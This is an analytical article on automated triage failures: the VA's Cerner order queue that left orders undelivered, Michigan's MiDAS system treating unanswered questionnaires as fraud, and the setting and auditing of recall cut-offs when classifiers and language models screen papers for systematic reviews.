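VA OIG called the queue a "dysfunction" in a draft, but dropped the word from the final report after officials and Oracle objected that the queue was a function of the software and not a coding error. VA OIG accepted that the queue worked as intended, but concluded that its design and operation had led to harm. The software would therefore have passed a test that only compared it with its specification. Other Cerner customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a user forum since at least 2014.

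### What happened to the patients

Of the undelivered orders, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as appointments, heart tracings and referrals. In June 2021, the Veterans Health Administration, the branch of the department that runs its hospitals, began a clinical review. The reviewers completed 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, roughly one for every nine assessments, but the reviewed orders may not be typical of the rest. They classed 2 of the events as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. "Minor" meant that the patient had no injury and did not need a longer stay or a higher level of care. VA OIG did not independently verify the review's figures.

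One of the two major cases involved a homeless veteran in their sixties who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks, but the order went to the unknown queue and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan for self-harm and was admitted to a psychiatric ward.

To rescue an order from the queue, staff only had to cancel it and enter it again with a valid location. In this case they had four weeks to do so without delaying the patient's care, but nobody noticed in time. The Veterans Health Administration scored each of the new system's risks for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and rated the unknown queue major, frequent and "very difficult to detect".

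### Twenty months of repairs

The first sign of the problem was patients asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the lost orders four days after the launch, and Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 of them the next day. The remaining repairs took much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | The technician files the first trouble ticket |
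| June 2021 | A health official suggests removing unlinked locations from the menu |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing them |
| February 2022 | The software begins to alert clinicians who choose an unlinked location |
| March 2022 | Department staff can produce their own report of what is in the queue |
| May 2022 | VA OIG runs the report and finds 206 orders |
| June 2022 | VA OIG runs it again and finds 522 |

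Until March 2022, hospital staff depended on a Cerner employee to send them a daily list of the orders in the queue.

VA OIG ran the June report on the morning of a meeting with department officials, who said that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The department later wrote that 28 was Spokane's average for May. The 522 orders in the report came from all six hospitals then using the system. An official also said that Spokane had only 5 orders in its queue on the day of the meeting, which would leave about 517 at the other five hospitals. Spokane's average had been 1,221 in December 2020, so the repairs and daily checks had apparently worked there, but the officials were using the hospital with the most practice to describe the whole programme.

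The first level of the clinical review of the backlog took more than 400 hours, a second check by physicians took nearly 56, and a hospital leader estimated that local staff spent another 597 finishing the work. If all that time went on the 1,286 orders in the review, it averages about 50 minutes per order. An alert at signing would have taken perhaps a few seconds of the clinician's time.

Spokane's staff afterwards spent an estimated 165 hours watching the queue between November 2021 and early May 2022, more than six hours a week. They had to open the patient's chart to tell an urgent order from a trivial one. One hospital leader described burnout from "a constant state of hypervigilance", and another pointed out that watching the queue took time away from patients.

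### The department's objections

Donald Remy, then the department's deputy secretary, accepted both of VA OIG's recommendations but disputed much of the report. He called the queue an ordinary failsafe that caught undeliverable orders for staff to correct. He said unfilled orders were mainly due to human error, such as data entry mistakes, and the backlog had built up because neither the hospital nor Cerner managed the queue. VA OIG replied that the software let clinicians sign invalid orders and made those orders look successful. Remy was partly right, because clinicians did choose the wrong locations, but the older system shows that software can catch that mistake in time.

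Remy also argued that the radiology orders, 77% of the total, should not be counted. Patients could walk in for these scans, so in Remy's view clinicians had generated the orders by mistake and no patient had missed care. VA OIG counted them because radiology staff had to deal with each one to make sure the patient received the right care. Some of those patients may well have had their scans anyway, but the hospital discovered the problem through patients who were waiting for scans. Even without radiology, 2,512 orders went undelivered.

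The two sides also disagreed about whether Cerner had warned the department. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop later that year. VA OIG asked the official who had supposedly approved the queue, and that official's supervisor, and both said they had not known about the queue before the launch. A general mention in a meeting would have been little use if the people who had to empty the queue never heard of it.

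One of Remy's objections was that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest "emphatically" opposed removing the queue because they thought it made patients safer now that they knew how to use it. VA OIG called the choice between keeping and removing the queue a false one, since the department could keep it and still reduce the risk. The leaders' view is understandable, because some orders will always fail to match, and a list that somebody checks is better than losing them.

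### What has happened since

In July 2022, Deputy Inspector General David Case told a House subcommittee that hundreds of orders were still in the queue that month and that Oracle had confirmed the need for further updates (*Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, 2022). According to HIStalk, a health technology news site, Oracle concluded that the queue's designers had allowed for human error instead of reducing it. Oracle planned to redesign the queue. The company later supplied a fix, but the department was not yet sure that it had solved the problem, according to Federal News Network's *VA ‘not confident’ EHR issues preventing future rollouts are resolved*.

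In September 2022, VA OIG closed as "not implemented" its recommendation to review Cerner's failure to inform the department. In February 2023, it closed its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the repairs, as implemented. Two months later, the department paused most new launches because of wider problems with the system.

The rollout resumed in April 2026 at four sites in Michigan. Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026) reports that the department and Oracle have addressed the unknown queue, although clinicians at the early sites still have other difficulties with the software. The article doesn't give a current count of orders in the queue. By November, the system had gone live at 13 sites in 2026, and the department planned 26 more for 2027, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from the Government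 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Officials told GAO that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets. However, Graham's *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system* (2026) reports that the association representing the department's physicians and dentists asked for a pause and for independent reviews of patient safety.

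### The same queue in military hospitals

The Defense Department uses a version of the same Cerner software, and its Inspector General (DoD OIG) checked whether the queue had done similar damage there. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) counted 347,918 scheduling requests that went to the queue between January 2021 and December 2023. No one was required to monitor them, and the software did not warn clinicians when it misrouted a request. Clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited did not know about the queue.

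Even so, the auditors found no missed care in a random sample of 110 of the 2,676 requests at those two hospitals. Patients had received the care in 93 cases, and patients or staff had cancelled the request in 13. The auditors could not verify the other 4, in which clinicians had referred patients to outside providers. The software sent only the scheduling request to the queue and kept the order itself on the patient's chart. Clinicians at the hospitals said this prevented missed care because anyone treating the patient could find the order there.

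This is evidence that an unwatched queue can be fairly harmless if staff have another way to find the item, but it is weaker than it looks. The auditors did not apply the result to other hospitals, because the agency that runs them could not confirm that the list of requests was complete or accurate. Finding no missed care in a sample of 106 is also compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, or nearly 10,000 patients' requests if the two hospitals were typical. The audit also does not report how long patients waited. One VA patient with uncontrolled diabetes had an appointment with a pharmacist 14 months late, and a check of whether the care eventually took place would have counted that order as fulfilled. Some requests were cancelled because patients had not scheduled their appointments, but the lost requests were what should have prompted staff to help them do so.

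DoD OIG recommended checking the queue at least every quarter and adding an alert before a request went there. The military health agency offered to retrain staff to run the report, but it did not want headquarters to monitor the queue. It would consider an alert as long as clinicians could still sign the order, since blocking signatures might delay tests. DoD OIG treated both recommendations as unresolved.

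### What a holding queue needs

A triage system needs a queue for items it cannot place, and that queue is safe only if it has an owner, an alert and a count of the items in it.

The queue's owner is a named person whose job includes emptying it. Access to a report is not enough. Military staff could run one, but the clinicians the auditors met had never heard of it. After the problems in Spokane, the department began assigning one person and two substitutes at each new hospital to check the queue every day, so that it would not fill up while someone was on holiday.

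The alert should reach the person who created the item, preferably before the item enters the queue. The older VA system did this by refusing the signature. The military agency's worry about delay is reasonable, but a system can accept an order and still show its true status. The department added a menu option called "VA Needs Scheduling Location", which sends an order to a separate queue for correction. A clinician who chooses it knows that the order is not yet on its way. Removing impossible locations from the menu is even better, because it prevents the error without adding another warning that busy people may ignore.

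Staff should track the age of the oldest item in the queue as well as the total, because the same total can mean a short wait or a long one. In a steady queue, the average wait in days equals the average number of items divided by the number that arrive each day. A queue of 28 orders means a wait of about a day if 28 arrive daily, but four weeks if only one does. Four weeks was the whole period in which the psychiatric patient should have had a follow-up. Staff can also find faults by reviewing the queue. At a military hospital in San Antonio, an official noticed in the queue report that a missing location was misrouting heart-related orders. The hospital filed a ticket, and the software now fills in a default location for certain orders of that kind.

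VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes the case of a patient at the VA hospital in Columbus, Ohio, who had a history of suicide attempts and drug use and missed a mental health appointment in 2022. Staff left voicemail messages and sent a letter that day, but the software failed to put the missed appointment in the rescheduling queue, so nothing prompted them to make the further calls the rules required. The patient died of an accidental overdose six weeks later. VA OIG concluded that the lack of contact may have contributed, and it also criticised the care the patient had received before then. An administrator reported the routing fault eight days after the death, and Oracle recorded a fix ten weeks after the report. The queue would have looked normal to anyone watching it, so to find the fault staff would have had to compare the number of missed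 appointments with the number of entries in the queue.

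## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which took no reply as proof of fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. If a person suspected of fraud did not answer a questionnaire, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud and began to collect the money. This default was the opposite of the one in the Spokane hospital software, which took no action on orders it could not place. MiDAS followed fixed rules. David Lawson, the judge in one of the lawsuits that followed, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

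The state had reasons to automate. Claims had surged during the 2007 to 2009 recession, and the agency's mainframe was 30 years old. State auditors reported that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years and might have missed overpayments worth millions of dollars (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024). CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh.

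### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, fraud requires that the claimant caused an overpayment through an intentional and material misstatement or omission. Lawson's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS determined that a claimant had committed fraud.

The software compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported each quarter, and flagged anyone who had received both in the same quarter. This is weak evidence of fraud, because someone who loses a job halfway through a quarter will usually have received both. To check whether the wages and benefits covered the same weeks, the agency asked the employer for weekly earnings. If the employer did not supply them, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks.

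Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging the wages over all 13 weeks assigns $500 to each, so the worker appears to have hidden $3,500 of wages while claiming benefits. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice listing earnings of $733.45 in each of 13 weeks.

For each flag, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the claimant's last address on file or, if they had chosen to go paperless, put it in their online account. Paperless claimants also got an email asking them to check the account, but it did not mention fraud. The software searched six years of past claims, so some recipients had stopped claiming long ago and had little reason to log in. When letters came back as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same address.

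The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had answered no to the first question. So did anyone who answered that another person had filed the claim or reported to the agency for them.

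Paperless claimants had 10 days to reply and the others had 14. If they missed the deadline, the rules produced a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. The agency's previous form had warned claimants of this consequence, but the new one did not. Most of the fraud findings that the US Department of Labor examined were automatic decisions based on an unreturned questionnaire.

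MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number. One explained the overpayment. The other accused the claimant of deceit without giving a reason to think the error was deliberate. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, on top of repayment and interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for the overpayment and $28,380 for the penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment and had the tax authorities divert the claimant's refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

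### What the 93% is a share of

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings in stages. The first stage covered cases the computer had decided, and its results are the best known. Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had upheld 1,462 of these findings and overturned 20,965. The agency published results for cases with some staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and totals for both kinds of case in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

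| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-decided, reported January 2017 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Staff involved, reported May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Computer-decided, final count, August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final count, August 2017 | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

Each percentage is a share of fraud findings, not of all claims or flags. The final count covers 62,784 findings against 49,910 people and excludes 4,955 findings that had gone through appeals. If that count includes the first 22,427 cases, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-decided findings.

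Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. Some of those people may have committed fraud, but an unreturned form could not prove it. The agency reviewed only people it had accused, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much fraud MiDAS missed.

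Staff involvement prevented fewer of the errors than might be expected. Lawson's opinion describes employees who recorded that no reply had arrived and then applied the same decision rules as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers from an old paper form and opened the investigation. About four hours later, the software closed the case with a finding of fraud, yet an agency examiner swore that she had made the decision herself. The two groups in the review are therefore less distinct than they look. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of its findings might have been automatic in the sense used in a federal lawsuit, but its final count put 64% in the computer-decided group.

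Much of the remaining trouble came from the data. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in the staff-involved cases reported in May 2017. Another 15% came after reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a fault in importing data, so the software often accused people without all the necessary information.

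### Why appeals corrected so few findings

An appeal can undo a fraud finding only if the accused person knows about the accusation. People who appealed usually won. State auditors found that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals settled only 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total, while the later review reversed 43,928 that nobody had appealed, according to a count published by SBAM, a small-business association. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have accounted for only about one in ten overturned findings. In the earlier formula for reversible actions, this fraction is the chance that someone notices a mistake in time.

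The agency did not mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason, and many people learned of the accusation only after the 30 days had passed. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire to a house she had moved out of. It took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refund between May 2014 and July 2016. When it reconsidered her case that October, the letter with the result came back as undeliverable. People who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to an audit reported by FOX 17 (2016).

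Some claimants in the court record may have known about the questionnaire. Someone logged in to Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and Cahoo admitted to regularly deleting the agency's emails. Someone also logged in to Mendyk's account regularly. But a person may log in without opening a letter, or open it without realising that it contains an accusation of fraud. The agency had no way to tell these cases from a deliberate refusal to answer.

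Once collection began, it was hard to stop. The manager of the collections unit testified that she had no power to halt it. Her staff told callers who wanted to dispute a finding to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy barred transfers between its toll-free numbers. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

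Three of the five people who brought the Cahoo lawsuit had filed for bankruptcy. In January 2017, the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel Cahoo's debt, arguing that it arose from fraud. The agency overturned its fraud finding about a month later. Other claimants lost homes to foreclosure or had trouble signing a lease, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, and returning the money years later would not have undone those harms.

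In August 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people were owed no refund because the agency had not yet collected anything from them. Among the staff-involved reversals reported that May, only 13% led to a refund. In the months between a finding and the first seizure, the agency could have checked its work and reversed mistakes before taking any money.

### The lawsuits

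Claimants filed a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in April 2015. That August, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the Department of Labor reported that the state had broken federal law by, among other things, using estimated wages and not having staff assess intent.

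On 11 January 2017, a judge approved an agreement to halt collection until staff had reviewed each finding and upheld it with a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). The parties settled the case on 2 February. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency would send fraud findings by post as well as email, use wage records that showed which week someone earned the money, and delay collection during an appeal.

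The Cahoo lawsuit sought damages from officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. In December 2020, Lawson found strong evidence that the procedures failed basic requirements of due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. But he refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, because the system's faults had harmed people in different ways. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the two remaining officials were immune. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and that no earlier case clearly made this unlawful. Claims against two companies were still pending.

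Claimants brought a class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in the state courts in 2015. On 26 July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 in the case that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if the law offered no other remedy. The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state later settled the case.

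### What to do when nobody answers

Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent ones, so it is not evidence if the questionnaire never arrived. Even when it is evidence, it may be weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged people committed fraud. If 60 of those 100 ignore the questionnaire, and so do 450 of the other 900, then 60 of the 510 silent people are guilty. That is about 12%, compared with 10% of everyone flagged.

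A safer default would therefore leave the question of intent open. The agency could still have sought repayment of a proven overpayment, which in Cahoo's case would have meant pursuing the $7,095 but holding back the $28,380 penalty. Meanwhile, it could have sent the claimant a letter that mentioned fraud, then phoned. If a letter came back, the agency should have looked for a new address. It could also have sought information from employers, though it had trouble making them provide weekly wages.

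If nobody replied, a person would have to decide on the evidence and could answer "not proven". CSG had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for examiners to review. But under its plan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier.

If the agency held cases, some people who committed fraud would escape the penalty because it could never prove intent, and others might learn to ignore its letters. As a rough estimate from the first stage of the review, holding all 22,427 cases would have delayed 1,462 findings that survived review and prevented 20,965 that did not, or about 14 for each one delayed. Waiting also put little money at risk when the benefits had already ended, as they had for the four plaintiffs in the 2023 ruling. For someone still receiving $362 a week, the amount Cole was said to have been overpaid,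 a four-week hold would put about $1,450 at risk.

Michigan could also have afforded to have examiners review these cases, given that MiDAS cost $47 million. At an hour per case, the 40,195 findings made by computer would have occupied about a dozen full-time examiners over the 22 months.

Paying people who don't qualify can also be expensive. Bridge Michigan reports that state auditors blamed ineffective processes for an estimated $10.2 billion in pandemic-era payments to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. That total includes more than fraud, and it does not show what human review of accusations would cost. Still, losses on this scale are a reason not to pay every doubtful claim without investigating further.

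Federal rules for all states require a public employee to establish the facts and decide eligibility, and the Department of Labor told Michigan in 2015 that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. By December 2020, Michigan had also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer. The law's effect depends largely on how the agency applies the word "solely", since its reviewers reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had taken part. People still have 30 days to challenge a finding in 2026, according to Michigan Legal Help's *Getting Unemployment Benefits*.

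## Screening research papers: choosing a cut-off when the rejects are never read

Michigan's agency at least tried to notify people whom its software wrongly accused of fraud, but nobody is notified when software wrongly rejects a research paper. This is a serious problem for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and weigh them together. Cochrane, the largest producer of such reviews in medicine, has its authors search several databases with deliberately broad terms. A search may return thousands of titles and abstracts, of which a few dozen belong in the review. Screeners read the abstracts, reject most, and read the remaining papers in full.

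Screeners keep a paper when in doubt. If the abstract is missing or too short to judge, for example, they get the full text. Reading the full text of a wrongly kept paper takes a colleague a few minutes, but a wrongly rejected paper goes unnoticed and can leave the review with the wrong conclusion.

### Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials

About 90% of Cochrane reviews aim to include only randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Software that recognises these trials can therefore save work in thousands of reviews. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes the classifier that Cochrane adopted. The classifier scores each record's title and abstract, discards records that score below a cut-off, and passes the rest to Cochrane Crowd, a group of volunteers who check them.

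The team trained the classifier on 280,620 records from Embase, a medical database, in which the volunteers had found 20,454 trials. The team then chose the cut-off using a separate set of 49,025 records from 2000 and 2001. Specialists had labelled these after reading the full papers, and 1,587 were trials. Cochrane's search experts had asked for a recall of at least 99% and ranked this above saving work. The team sorted the records by score, went down the list until it had passed 99% of the trials, and used the score at that point as the cut-off.

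At that cut-off the classifier discarded 58% of the records, and only about one in 12 of those it kept was a trial. Choosing a cut-off by recall still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is, although it doesn't require stating that judgment as the earlier formulas do. The roughly 28,400 discarded records contained about 16 trials, so a person would have had to read nearly 1,800 of them to recover one. At half a minute each, that is about 15 hours. Discarding the records unread therefore made sense only if recovering a trial was worth no more than about 15 hours of reading.

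The last test used 58,283 studies already included in 4,296 Cochrane reviews. About a quarter of the studies, 14,276, had records with very little text, meaning an abstract of under 400 characters or a title of under 15. The classifier's results for these records were very different from its results for the rest.

| Studies | Number | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough text | 44,007 | 224 | 0.5% |
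| Too little text | 14,276 | 3,376 | 24% |
| All | 58,283 | 3,600 | 6.2% |

Cochrane sends the short records to the volunteers without using the classifier's score. This rule applies the screeners' convention about doubtful papers to software. If the volunteers find all the relevant studies among these records, as Thomas and colleagues assume, the rule saves 15 times as many studies as the classifier loses among the longer records. The true ratio may be lower, since some records in the test were editorials or letters, which the classifier was right to reject.

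The 224 lost studies were mostly old. The classifier had learned from recent records, and researchers now mention randomisation in the title or abstract more often because reporting guidelines require it. The losses affected 178 reviews. Thomas and colleagues think this overstates the harm, because reviewers also find trials by checking reference lists and writing to researchers, but they did not test whether any review's conclusion would have changed. They also counted a study as lost only if the classifier rejected every report of it. The test contained only trials that earlier reviewers had found, so it could not show whether the old search methods tended to miss the same trials as the classifier.

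In 2018 the classifier saved the volunteers from screening 185,039 of 449,480 records (41%). *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* reports that a newer model, also trained on the volunteers' labels, saves more work at about the same recall.

### Reading a sample of the rejects

Cochrane could count its misses because it had a list of trials that people had compiled without the classifier. A team reviewing a new question has no such list, and it cannot work out how many relevant papers it missed from the papers its software kept. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this with a short argument in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. A team that reads only the kept papers sees the same thing whether none of the rejects are relevant or all of them are, so it has to read some rejects to tell the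 difference.

Suppose the software rejects 10,000 papers and the team finds 200 relevant ones among the rest. The team then reads 300 rejects chosen at random, and none is relevant. If a share *p* of the rejects were relevant, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1% of the rejects, or 100 missed papers. If the software did miss 100, it found only 200 of the 300 relevant papers, or 67%.

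A clean sample is weak evidence here because relevant papers are rare among the rejects even when the software has missed many of them. If it had missed 50 relevant papers, its recall would be 80%, which most reviewers would consider poor. A sample of 300 rejects would contain one or two of those 50 on average, and 22% of such samples would contain none.

The table shows how many rejects the team would have to read, without finding anything relevant, to be 95% confident of a given recall.

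| Recall to establish | Most papers missed | Rejects to read |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 570 |
| 90% | 22 | 1,220 |
| 95% | 10 | 2,380 |
| 99% | 2 | 6,320 |

To establish the recall that Cochrane asked of its classifier, the team would have to read nearly two thirds of the pile, which would defeat the purpose of the software. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better. The number of papers to read grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses the team will tolerate, even if the team chooses each paper based on those it has already read. Reading the rejects that scored just below the cut-off would probably turn up more misses, but it cannot establish an upper limit on the number further down unless the team already trusts the scores.

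Checking a larger pile means reading a much smaller share of it. If the software rejected 100,000 papers and the team found 2,000 relevant ones, the team would need to read about 2,800 rejects to establish 95% recall. That is 3% of the pile, compared with 24% in the smaller review. This check is practical for an organisation that runs one classifier for thousands of reviews, but often not for a team doing a single review.

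If the team finds one relevant paper in its sample of 300, the best estimate is 33 missed papers and a recall of 86%, but the upper bound rises to about 157 missed papers, and recall could be as low as 56%. Even good software will often fail a strict check. If it missed only 5 papers, for a recall of 98%, a sample of 2,380 would include at least one of them about three times in four.

All these figures hold only if the team fixes the cut-off before it looks at the sample and the people reading the sample recognise the relevant papers in it. If the team finds a missed paper and adjusts the software to catch similar ones, it needs a new sample to test the adjusted version. If the readers overlook 13% of the relevant papers, the 300 clean readings are compatible with about 114 missed papers instead of 100.

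A small percentage can be misleading, as with overall error rates. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, an audit that limits missed items to 0.5% of the collection still allows half of the relevant items to be missed.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off and limit its expected miss rate. Applied to screening, it works much like Cochrane's procedure with a small safety margin. The team takes *n* papers it knows to be relevant and can raise the cut-off as long as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the target miss rate, where *k* is the number of those papers the software rejects. Adding 1 to both counts treats the next paper, which nobody has labelled yet, as if it were a miss.

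If the next relevant paper comes from the same source as the *n* labelled ones, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among all *n* + 1. When the cut-off is just high enough to reject exactly *k* labelled papers, the software misses the new paper only if its score is among the lowest *k* + 1.

With a large set of examples, the safety margin is small. Cochrane had 1,587 trials for choosing its cut-off. At 99% recall, a plain count would allow 15 misses and conformal risk control would allow 14. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a team with 1,000 labelled items and a 10% target aims for 9.91%. With only 20 relevant papers, however, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, unless the software keeps everything.

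The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, where a miss was a part of the polyp that the software failed to mark. They set a target of 10%, chose the cut-off with 1,000 images and measured the miss rate on 781 others, repeating this for 1,000 random divisions of the images. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have been above 10% in many of the divisions. A low average can also hide a high miss rate for one type of trial. If a tenth of the trials are surgical and the rest are drug trials, software that misses 10% of the surgical trials and none of the drug trials misses only 1% overall.

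The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024), which applies the method to lung scans, explains this informally as the labelled data being a representative sample for the new scan. Research papers can break this assumption because reporting habits change, as the classifier's trouble with old trials shows. Cochrane was fairly safe because it chose its cut-off on old records and uses it mainly on new ones, which are easier to classify. A team that chose its cut-off on new records and used it on old ones could miss far more than it expected. The labelled papers may also include only those that earlier software kept, which is the one-sided feedback described above. All of them would then score above the old cut-off, and the team would conclude that it misses nothing.

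As a partial remedy, Angelopoulos and colleagues give more weight to the labelled items that resemble the new ones. If old papers make up a tenth of the labelled set but half of the new search, each labelled old paper should count five times as much as it would without weighting. This works only if the labelled set contains some papers of every kind in the search, and if a given text is as likely to be relevant as before. Cochrane's classifier was trained almost entirely on records in English, so finding out how well it does on Chinese records, for example, would require labelling some of them, because no weighting of the English ones can show this.

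### Language models as screeners

A classifier like Cochrane's needs thousands of labelled records, but a language model can start with a review's written criteria. Recent tests have produced very different results.

| Screener | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR, a language-model workflow | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| Graduate-level researchers, same test | 81.7% | 1.9% |
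| GPT-4o | 85% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 20% |
| Open models, average over 515 prompts | 84% | 63% |

The first two rows come from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which used 32,357 citations from five reviews. The next four come from *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, which used five clinical questions. These had so few relevant papers that GPT-4o's true recall could be anywhere from 67% to 94%. The last row comes from *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, which compared prompts for Llama and Mistral models on four reviews. The reviews were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

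The rows aren't strictly comparable because the reviews differed, but the prompt study shows how much depends on the instructions and on how a team chooses them. It ranked prompts by F1, a score that combines recall with precision. The prompts with the best F1 found only 72% of the relevant papers, fewer than the average prompt, but scored well because they kept far fewer irrelevant ones. A team that chose its prompt by F1 would have saved about eight weeks of work but missed more than a quarter of the relevant papers.

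Choosing prompts for recall first seems to work better. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* used this approach with three models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90 to 100% of the relevant papers and reduced the reading by 62 to 97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced the reading most but found only 77 to 89% of the relevant papers. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies, so even a perfect result is weak evidence of high recall. Software that finds all 20 eligible studies in a review could have a true recall of 86%.

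Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* tested models on large batches of abstracts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better for high recall and GPT-5 for avoiding false alarms. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested eight newer models on an existing benchmark and concluded that they were not ready to replace people, and that the more expensive ones brought very little improvement. Clearer inclusion criteria improved recall slightly. These results may not carry over to medicine, because software engineering papers may be harder to screen than medical trials, which tend to have standardised abstracts.

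The models in that study also agreed on most decisions. A second model may therefore be a weaker check than a second person, because the two models could reject the same relevant papers.

When a language model answers only yes or no, a team has no cut-off to adjust. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) points out that reviewers then have no principled way to identify the ambiguous papers for a person to check. In the study, the model received each abstract along with the label and scores from a separate, smaller classifier. Across eight sets of drug studies, this raised the work saved at 95% recall by 5 percentage points and increased the text the model had to process by 28%.

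### People miss papers too

Screening software can be worth using even if it misses some relevant papers, because human screeners miss some too. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which 280 people on the Cochrane Crowd platform made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies, and a pair missed about 3%. The researchers compared with otto-SR missed 18%. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, which drew on 23 Cochrane reviews, the best human screener missed 22.5% of the relevant papers in a set of 800, and the best language model missed none.

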